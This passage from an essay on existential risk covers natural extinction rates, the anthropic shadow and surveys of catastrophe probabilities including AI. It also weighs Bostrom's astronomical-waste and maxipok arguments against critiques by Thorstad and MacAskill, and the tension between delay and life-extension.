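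The fossil record is consistent with these upper limits. Estimates of the extinction rate for mammals run as high as 1.8 per million species-years, which gives each species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year. A typical species in the human family tree seems to have lasted between 600,000 and 1 million years.

The calculation covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Air travel might make a natural disease more dangerous than it was for our ancestors, and nuclear weapons are entirely new. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious upper limit on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, but human-made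 risks can exceed natural ones without an extreme assumption.

### Whether survival misleads the survivors

People can only find themselves in a world where extinction has not happened, so their past may look safer than it was. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would leave no observers. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could be around to see. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had argued in 2005 that Earth's long survival might be no evidence of safety if intelligent observers need billions of years to evolve.

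Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their ceilings against this worry. They supposed that after *Homo sapiens* appeared, a further step, such as language or science, was needed before anyone could study the past. If that step could happen by chance at any time, correcting for it raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two. In a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would be those that did so quickly, so they would look back on a short past. A long past is therefore still evidence against high risk.

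The evidence disappears only if science takes a nearly fixed time of about 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks the anthropic shadow makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Thomas accepts that survivors see histories with unusually few catastrophes, but argues that survival is itself evidence of low risk and that the two effects cancel out.

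A hypothetical planet has lived through ten ages. Each age may bring a supervolcanic eruption, which has a 50% chance of ending all life. The inhabitants find traces of two eruptions and wonder whether the chance of an eruption per age is 20% or 60%. By ordinary reasoning, two eruptions in ten ages are about 28 times as probable at 20% as at 60%. But many planets with a 60% chance have died, and the survivors had eruptions in only about 43% of ages. If the inhabitants compared only surviving planets, they would find their record just 2.3 times as probable at 20%. This is the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. However, the planet's survival is also evidence for the lower rate, because a planet has a 35% chance of lasting ten ages at 20% and less than a 3% chance at 60%, a ratio of about 12.3. Multiplying this by 2.3 to include both pieces of evidence gives 28 again.

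A defender of the anthropic shadow could reject the last step by arguing that the inhabitants could not have observed anything except their own survival. Thomas replies that evidence should be judged by how probable each hypothesis makes it, even if no other evidence could have been observed. He imagines a Martian who studies Earth's record and whose existence does not depend on Earth's survival. The Martian would surely count that survival as evidence of low risk, and it would be odd if an Earthling with the same record had to ignore it. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, reached a similar conclusion.

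Thomas's reply seems right, although it depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers still dispute. Whether he is right matters little for the natural background risk, because its upper limit holds if he is and changes only slightly under most of the alternatives that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried.

### Early estimates

The early figures for human-made risks were personal judgements. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie put the risk at 30% over five centuries, according to the encyclopedia article *Global catastrophic risk*. That is about 7% a century if the risk is constant. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that, in his subjective opinion, setting the probability of an existential disaster lower than 25% "would be misguided". He gave no deadline or calculation. His figure covers bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, so it includes futures in which everybody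 survives but humanity never becomes posthuman. Someone who doesn't regard such a future as a disaster should expect a lower probability of disaster.

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives a figure for extinction alone, based on participants' best guesses in an informal survey at the institute's 2008 conference. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 19%. Respondents rated molecular nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI as the most likely causes, at 5% each.

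In the same survey, the median estimate of the chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people was 60%, but the median for extinction was only 0.05%. For superintelligent AI, the median was 10% for a million deaths and 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction. Respondents apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably cause extinction.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take these results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some blanks may have meant zero. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe also probably think one is more likely than most people do. The high ranking of nanotechnology now looks mistaken, since nobody has built a molecular assembler and later estimates rarely list nanotechnology separately.

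In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. That includes unrecoverable collapse and dystopia as well as extinction. He gave unaligned AI one chance in ten, engineered pandemics one in 30, and nuclear war and climate change one in 1,000 each. He put all natural causes apart from disease at about one in 10,000 together. He warned that the figures were meant to show the right order of magnitude. They also assume that people will take the risks more seriously over time.

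In an interview that year, he explained that his 10% figure for AI came from multiplying two estimates. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they did, about a 20% chance that humanity would lose control of its future. Neither number comes from data, but a critic can accept one and reject the other, which makes the estimate easier to argue with than a single overall figure.

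### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament to test whether argument and incentives would bring such judgements closer together. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The rest were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics.

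Participants first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams with others from their own group, and later in mixed teams. They could earn prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. The organisers could not award a prize for correctly forecasting extinction by 2100, so on the long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers. This encourages participants to consider others' views carefully, but it also rewards any mistake they all share.

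The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the organisers wanted forecasts from two groups with different claims to knowledge, experts and superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups' forecasts differed by a factor of about two on catastrophe, six on extinction, and nearly eight on extinction caused by AI.

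| Cause | 2008 conference: extinction by 2100 | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Experts, 2022: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | No separate figure | No figure | No figure |
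| All causes | 19% | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Months of discussion barely changed the views of the superforecasters or the experts, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* presents as the main surprise. Each side had a reasonable case. Extinction is very hard to cause because, as the review *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions where it is usually wise to predict little change, and that habit could fail with an unprecedented technology. The experts knew more about the dangers, but many had chosen their careers because they already thought the dangers were serious.

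The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025.

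Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders overestimated it only slightly. Anyone who estimated a low risk from AI by 2100 partly because powerful systems seemed far away now has a reason to raise that estimate, although underestimating the speed of progress does not by itself mean underestimating the danger.

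The 2100 deadline may explain much of the disagreement. In a follow-up project published in 2024, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics argue for eight weeks. The worried group ended with a median of about 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics with about 0.1%. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, the worried group gave roughly 40% and the sceptics roughly 30%. The sceptics mostly expected dangerous AI to come later, or people to have more time to respond.

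### The newest surveys

In September 2026, the research project AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers, which began in 2016. The answers were collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the researchers' median estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

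A year earlier, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The main question has no deadline, while another version limits it to the next hundred years. In 2023, the medians for all three versions were 5% or 10%, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* takes as a sign that the result is robust. It could equally mean that many people choose a round number for "unlikely but worrying" and pay little attention to the date.

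There is better evidence that the wording of a question affects the forecast. In the latest round, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. Employers could presumably automate every job soon after the first of these happened, so a gap of 56 years is hard to justify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such framing effects as a general weakness of expert surveys.

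Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and those at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because they now publish less. The answers also predate the advances of 2025 and 2026.

Estimates vary greatly with who gives them. Attendees at a public Harvard event on AI and existential risk gave a median estimate of about 50% before it began. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit of leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Yet in a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open question. These results don't necessarily conflict, since someone can think a disaster is 10% likely and worry more about something else, but the contrast is a reason not to treat any one group as "the experts".

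AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in a September 2026 interview that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said in the interview that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) also arrived at 10% by putting the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The models were trained on text that contains many human estimates, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

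Some alarming results concern disasters much smaller than existential ones. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if business continues as usual. Catastrophic meant harm such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large.

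The evidence indicates that human-made risks are greater than natural ones, and most recent estimates rank AI as the largest risk or close to it. The evidence does not show whether existential risk this century is closer to 1% or 20%. The answer depends largely on which forecasters one trusts, and none of them has a track record on questions of this kind.

### Forecasts of the hopes

In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, researchers imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided a probability of 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The mean answers were 23% for "extremely good", 29% for "on balance good", 21% for neutral, 18% for "on balance bad" and 9% for "extremely bad". The medians were 10% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad".

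On this scale the best outcome looks more likely than the worst. But the survey's example of an extremely good outcome was rapid growth in human flourishing, which could mean a rich world of ordinary humans, without longer lives, greater intelligence or uploading. The figures are also fragile. The mean chance of an extremely bad outcome was 9% on this question, but researchers who answered the separate question on extinction and disempowerment gave 16.2%.

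Ord also thinks there is about a one-in-two chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually achieves something close to the best future open to it. He gives no date for this, and he leaves open what the best future is, so it need not be a transhumanist one.

Other surveys report how many researchers expect a given outcome, rather than how probable they think it is. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be very or fairly good, while 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative. The 48.5% is not the probability of a good outcome, because everyone in that group might still see a one-in-five chance of disaster.

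In 2021 the demographers Michael Pearce and Adrian Raftery of the University of Washington estimated a 13% chance that anyone will reach the age of 130 by 2100. They extrapolated from death rates at extreme ages, so their estimate would no longer hold if a treatment slowed ageing, which is the transhumanists' main hope. Without such a treatment, the average lifespan of 150 that Amodei hopes for is very unlikely.

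In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad and Olshansky made a well-known bet on whether such a treatment will arrive. Austad bet that someone already alive would reach 150, and Olshansky bet against it. The winner's heirs will collect in 2150. De Grey has estimated a 50% chance of reaching longevity escape velocity by 2036. His estimate is a serious claim from a specialist, but he has spent his career promoting the idea and has no comparable past successes to judge it by.

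In a survey published in 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 312 neuroscientists about memory and brain emulation. The median respondent expected an emulated worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. They also gave about a 40% chance that someone could in principle create an emulation from a well-preserved brain. These forecasts are much less optimistic than Kurzweil's, but they assume roughly normal scientific progress, and a superintelligence could make the dates irrelevant.

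Kurzweil has the longest record of dated optimistic predictions. In 2010 he reviewed his 147 forecasts for 2009 and counted 127 (86%) as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, judged fewer than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 to be true. His predictions for 2019 did worse in a similar exercise, with more than half judged plainly wrong.

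Ray Kurzweil's record seems to be better on computers than on human longevity. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. Many specialists thought this absurdly early, but in 2025 a language model passed a version with five-minute conversations. He also predicted that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019, but in the United States it was about 79 that year. His forecasts of longevity escape velocity therefore deserve less weight than his forecasts about AI.

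None of these surveys gives a probability that people will become posthuman and be better off for it. It is also unclear what a forecaster should count as success in gaining a wider range of emotions or deeper forms of meaning.

### Why the two sets of figures cannot be subtracted

The researchers' average of 23% for an extremely good outcome can't be meaningfully compared with their later average of 18.3% for extinction or disempowerment, because the 23% assumes that machines can already do every task, while the 18.3% covers any future advance in AI. An "extremely good" world may also contain no posthumans, and a disempowered humanity may still be alive. Including the forecasts about ageing and uploading would mix in deadlines of 2036, 2100 and 2125.

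Better surveys could fix the dates and definitions, but the two outcomes would still depend on the same technology. Ord gives a 50% chance that superhuman AI arrives this century and a 20% chance of losing control if it does. If there were also a 40% chance that its arrival would bring long and excellent lives, the overall chances would be 10% for the catastrophe and 20% for the good outcome. If superhuman AI were certain to arrive, those chances would double to 20% and 40%, and the gap between them would grow from 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the technology would be no safer.

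The good and the bad outcomes can both happen. For example, doctors might cure ageing in the 2040s before an engineered pandemic kills everyone in the 2070s.

To judge a policy, people need to know the chance of each outcome with and without it. If losing control led to catastrophe half the time, a ten-year delay that lowered the chance of losing control from 20% to 15% and changed nothing else would lower the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 7.5%. If the delay also let a more reckless developer build the technology first, the risk might rise. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases with surveys that cover only the likelihood of catastrophe.

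## Why a very large future puts safety before speed

If a ten-year delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 7.5%, whether it is worthwhile depends on how the benefits people would lose in those ten years compare with the value of the future it protects. Bostrom made this comparison in 2003 and concluded that, for anyone who gives future lives the same weight as present ones, even a small gain in safety is worth far more than an early start.

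### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* with an apparent argument for speed. Stars are giving off unused energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people with good lives, so each year before humanity settles space means the loss of the lives that year's energy could have supported.

Bostrom's order-of-magnitude estimate starts from the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way. Computers built with advanced nanotechnology might get 10⁴² operations a second out of each star, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each star could therefore support 10²⁵ emulated people at once, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, a century of delay prevents 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives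 a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

Bostrom also gives a more cautious estimate, which does not assume that a computer program could be a person. If 10 billion biological humans lived around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean about 30 trillion fewer lives. Bostrom says only that the number is over ten trillion.

Delaying space settlement loses a few years of a very long future, while extinction loses all of it. The calculation therefore gives a utilitarian reason to put everything into faster technology only if humanity is certain to settle space eventually.

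Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He gives little of the working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that a spacefaring civilisation could last until a fixed date a billion years from now, that each year of it is equally valuable, and that humanity has an 80% chance of founding it. The expected length of that civilisation is then 800 million years. A safer policy that raises the chance to 81% but delays the founding by d years gives 0.81 × (1 billion − d), which is more than 800 million if d is less than about 12.3 million. If the policy raised the chance from 99% to 100%, the limit would be exactly 10 million.

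The huge populations don't affect this comparison, because they multiply both sides equally. A billion years of ordinary people on Earth would give the same result. A reader who considers emulation and space settlement unrealistic can therefore still accept Bostrom's conclusion, provided that the future is very long and its late years count as much as its early ones.

Bostrom says that the conclusion could still hold with some discounting of future goods, which means giving them less weight the later they come. The discount rate would have to be tiny, because at 1% a year, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% justifies a delay of only about 15 months. Economists often use rates of several percent, though many philosophers see no reason why a person's happiness should matter less merely because it comes later.

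### People who value only existing lives

Bostrom also considers utilitarians with a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive has a realistic chance of living to see humanity settle space, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, the world's population when he wrote. He regards that as an enormous disaster, but on a similar scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important without taking priority over everything else.

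But medicine or superintelligence might extend some people's lives long enough for them to share in that future. Because technological forecasts fail so often, Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%. Those people might gain billions of years of subjective life. How much that is worth depends on whether extra resources keep improving life. Extra money does not, since Bill Gates is not vastly happier than many people of modest means. Resources that buy more years and greater mental capacities might keep their value much longer. If so, even a 1% chance of gaining them would outweigh everything else in the calculation.

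A person-affecting utilitarian has to consider two dangers, because people alive today could die in a catastrophe or die of old age before the benefits of new technology arrive. Faster progress reduces the second danger even if it increases the first. Bostrom therefore says that a total utilitarian should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed, while a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the two. The right balance depends on how fast people are dying and how much risk a delay would remove.

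### Maxipok and enhancement

The argument supports maxipok, a rule that Bostrom had already proposed in his 2002 paper on existential risks. Maxipok is the rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom restates it as a rule of thumb for people who act out of impersonal concern for humanity, and accepts that there are other moral aims. Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since no action can rule out extinction, under maximin people should assume that the end is coming and enjoy themselves.

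The same paper offers a more modest estimate of what is at stake. If a billion people lived on Earth at any given time for the next billion years, there would be 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. With emulations throughout the reachable universe, Bostrom gets at least 10⁵² lives. He says that even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give 10³⁰, but the argument holds with either figure.

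For a utilitarian who follows maxipok, a cure for ageing is well worth having, but it can wait. About 55 million people die each year. Even if a treatment would save all of them, and each death counts as the loss of a whole life, delaying it for a year would be worthwhile if the delay lowered existential risk by more than about half a millionth of one percentage point, on the Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives.

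The utilitarian should therefore pursue enhancement when it is safe, and should not hurry if hurrying adds to the risk. She should also oppose a permanent ban, which could be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definitions. If enhancement would make humanity safer, she should not wait, because delay would add to the danger.

Nobody can measure a change in risk as small as half a millionth of a percentage point, so the utilitarian has to guess whether a delay would raise or lower the risk. The decision whether to delay depends almost entirely on that guess.

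### If the danger never passes

Bostrom's calculation assumes that if humanity survives its present dangers, it will probably go on surviving. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much the result depends on this assumption by accepting the utilitarian premises and changing only the forecast of survival.

In his simplest model, each century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1−r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

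v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r.

At r = 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At r = 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If safety work cuts this century's risk r by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, it raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1−r)/r for all later ones, a total of v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv.

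The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it from 20% to 10% is worth half a century, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%, because the reduction is ten times smaller but the future it protects is ten times longer. Even eliminating this century's risk adds no more than the value of one century. Thorstad points out that an action that cut the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

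Reducing risk by one percentage point is worth less when risk is high. Going from 20% to 19% removes a fraction f = 0.05 of the risk, which is worth 0.05v, or five years, while going from 2% to 1% is worth 50 years. High risk leaves more to prevent, but if it persists, there is also much less future to protect. This is awkward for people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value.

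It also undermines Bostrom's case for accepting long delays. Suppose that the risk stays at 20% a century forever, and that a new technology would double the value of every year after it arrives. Delaying it to reduce this century's risk by one percentage point is then worthwhile only if the delay is shorter than about 12 years. If the technology would multiply the value of each year a million times, the limit is about six years. Governments might consider delays of that length, so on these assumptions safety no longer automatically takes priority over speed.

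Thorstad tries several ways to restore the large numbers. Later centuries might be more valuable than this one. For example, if settlers spread through space in all directions at a steady speed, the value of a century might grow with the cube of time. A 10% cut in this century's risk would then be worth about 60v at r = 20%, compared with 0.1v in the simplest model, and 75 billion v at r = 0.02%. Growth therefore helps far more if the risk is already low. Safety work might also reduce the risk in every future century, but at r = 20% a permanent 10% cut adds only five-ninths of v.

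### A time of perils

The large numbers return if the danger is temporary. Thorstad uses the name "time of perils hypothesis", after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's, for the view that risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the risk afterwards is s per century, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

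fv[1 − (1−r)^N] + fr(1−r)^(N−1) × v(1−s)/s.

The part before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is always less than v. The rest is the added chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, and it has no such limit.

The table applies the formula to a dangerous period of one century, with r = 20%. It shows what reducing this century's risk to 19% would be worth, in years of civilisation at its present value.

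| Risk per century after this one | Value of one percentage point less risk this century |
|---|---|
| 20% (the danger never passes) | 5 years |
| 1% | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years |
| One in ten million | 10 million years |

The last row reproduces Bostrom's figure, because a risk of one in ten million per century gives an expected future of about a billion years. Bostrom's figure would fall to about 1.3 million years if the dangerous period lasted ten centuries, and to about 180 years if it lasted 50. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend a lot on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die anyway, so they should enjoy the time left.

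Bostrom's 2013 paper gives several reasons to expect lasting safety after technological maturity. No disaster on one planet could destroy a civilisation with many self-sufficient colonies. Few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could foresee most threats. He compares present humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which would be stable once it reached space but will crash if it burns only enough fuel to hover. Ord hopes that humanity will become more prudent and patient. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic growth model to argue that richer societies will spend more on safety.

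Thorstad considers these arguments too weak to explain such a large drop in risk. People think this century is dangerous because new technology brings new powers of destruction, and later technology will presumably be even more powerful. Bostrom himself compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, which represents a technology that makes mass destruction easy and has no defence. The urn is nearly empty at technological maturity, but humanity has to draw most of the balls to get there.

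Thorstad also doubts that wisdom would be enough. If a country with 5% of the world's people came to care about everyone equally, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to reduce existential risk. That would be a great improvement, but the risk has to fall by a factor of two million to get from the top row of the table to the bottom.

A colony on Mars would protect humanity against an asteroid, but an engineered virus or a hostile superintelligence might reach the colony too. Colonies around other stars would be safer because they would be farther away, but we probably won't have them for many millennia. They could still matter eventually, because natural risk would remain even if people eliminated every danger of their own making. Ord puts that risk at about one in 10,000 a century, which would keep humanity in the fourth row of the table until it spread to other stars.

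Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that advanced AI could put the world under a single decision-maker able to manage every later risk. He says it raises too many questions for one paper. The omission is large because AI is at or near the top of most recent risk estimates. If most of the danger comes from the transition to superintelligence, surviving that transition might remove much of it.

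The best reply to Thorstad is that the case for reducing risk doesn't require confidence in lasting safety. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk falls to one in ten million per century after this one, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would still add about 100,000 years to humanity's future on average. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to surviving a billion years. It adds that even a constant risk might be much lower than pessimists think. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, for example, believes that the annual risk of 0.1% used in the British government's Stern Review of climate change was at least ten times too high.

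Thorstad has shown that the arguments for lasting safety are incomplete, but not that lasting safety has no realistic chance. A critic who puts that chance at one in a million can still reject Bostrom's conclusion, because the chance would justify only ten more years of delay for each percentage point of existential risk removed. Anyone who distrusts calculations that multiply small probabilities by enormous values will also give the reply less weight.

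### Whether survival is too narrow a goal

A government or AI system powerful enough to end the danger permanently could make its other decisions permanent too. Under maxipok, those decisions matter only if they amount to a catastrophe. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) agreed with Bostrom that the far future matters most, but argued that preventing extinction is only one way to improve it. Some early choices are very hard to reverse, such as the layout of the QWERTY keyboard or the wording of the US Constitution. If such a choice made the whole future slightly better, it might be worth as much as a reduction in existential risk.

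The philosopher William MacAskill developed this idea in Forethought's 2025 essay series, *Better Futures*. He distinguishes "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if humanity survives. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) writes that humanity, if it survives, will probably achieve only a small fraction of what it could have.

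*Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* repeats his main example, in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, can expect 10% of the value of the best feasible future (its "Flourishing"), for an overall expected value of 8%. Certain survival would raise the overall figure to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the future perfect if humanity survives would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

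This comparison shows how much room there is for improvement, but nobody can make the future perfect. MacAskill concedes that it is much less clear how to improve Flourishing, and calls this the strongest argument against his view. He adds that far fewer people are working on it.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, aim the criticism directly at maxipok. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. An action that changes P from P₀ to P₁ and K from K₀ to K₁ adds

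(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

Maxipok counts only the gain from lower risk, the part before the plus sign. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world in which terrorists with biological weapons pose a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5% worse. If K₀ is 100, the government adds 1 through safety and subtracts 5 through worse lives, yet maxipok still recommends it.

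Something similar could happen with enhancement. Suppose that in one future everybody can become posthuman, while in another the first owners of the technology keep most of its benefits and the world is half as good. If losing half the value is not drastic enough to count as a catastrophe, both outcomes are equally "OK".

Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly every likely future were either almost worthless or almost as good as possible. Bostrom suggested this defence in his reply to Beckstead, noting that getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe. He also thought that many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best path.

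MacAskill and Assadi doubt that civilisations would converge in this way. A dictator might not care what is good, or might avoid any argument that could change his aims. They also consider the view that value has an upper limit, which a hundred billion free and happy people might nearly reach. Many people find this intuitive, but suffering does not seem to have a matching limit, since a hell ten times the size seems far worse. If the possible good is limited and the possible harm is vastly greater, human survival itself could be a bad bet, so this view does not support maxipok.

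A third defence is that the best uses of resources may be thousands of times better than the others, so any future without them is worth almost nothing. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but they point out that different groups might divide up space. If people who use their resources in the best way control 30% of the stars, the future has roughly 30% of its possible value. Giving them a slightly larger share would make the future slightly better.

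All this matters only if such differences last. MacAskill and Assadi think the differences could last, because AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves exactly and checking the copies against the originals. Star systems may also be much easier to defend than to conquer, so the first division of space might be permanent. MacAskill and Assadi think some kind of permanent arrangement is at least as likely to begin this century as extinction is to happen. Nobody has tested any of this, and the claim about defending stars is especially speculative.

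A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the paper's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that MacAskill and Assadi refute a stricter rule than Bostrom may have intended and don't show that their alternatives would do better. Both points are reasonable. Bostrom told Beckstead that any principle can be protected from objections by weakening it to "do what is best", which gives no guidance. Beckstead admits that nobody could have predicted the long-term effects of Jesus's life. People who try to shape the values of the far future may therefore do harm by accident, whereas it is usually clear that lowering the chance of extinction is an improvement. But the world government example still shows that following maxipok can be a mistake when safety requires a permanent sacrifice.

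The criticism does not justify developing technology faster. MacAskill and Assadi suggest slowing the development of advanced AI through international agreements, temporarily banning claims to resources in space, and requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically. They want to give people more time before making irreversible decisions. If such a decision would affect the next billion years, improving it even slightly would justify a decade's delay.

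## Where the two agendas conflict

Delaying new technology by a decade to reduce existential risk is a small loss to someone who gives full weight to the next billion years. But hundreds of millions of people would die during that decade, and transhumanists hope that the technology could save many of them. The agendas of reducing risk and enhancing people therefore conflict over delay, as well as over access to dangerous knowledge, the authority of governments, the values that enhanced beings would keep, and the attention of donors and researchers. Someone who supports both agendas, as Bostrom does, faces all five conflicts.

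### Lives lost while waiting

Longevity advocates have long argued that caution might cause deaths. *The Proactionary Principle*, a 2004 post on Fight Aging!, warned that giving up research would lead to millions of avoidable deaths from disease and ageing.

Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* applies this argument to AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom quotes its main comparison, that developing superintelligence is like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, about 310 million would die during a five-year delay, although nobody knows how many of them a superintelligence could save.

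Haggstrom objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A patient can agree to risky surgery, but a company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone. Haggstrom thinks requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, so he suggests requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also points out that many people care about future generations, whose interests Bostrom deliberately leaves out.

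The consent objection is convincing against a company that acts alone. It supports delay less clearly, because people who are dying now have not agreed to wait either.

### DNA machines and open publication

A laboratory with its own DNA synthesis machine can make genetic material without waiting for a delivery, and it can also make a sequence that a careful supplier would refuse to sell. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom would prefer a small number of closely monitored companies to make DNA for everyone. This would make it harder to build a dangerous virus but would also slow some medical research.

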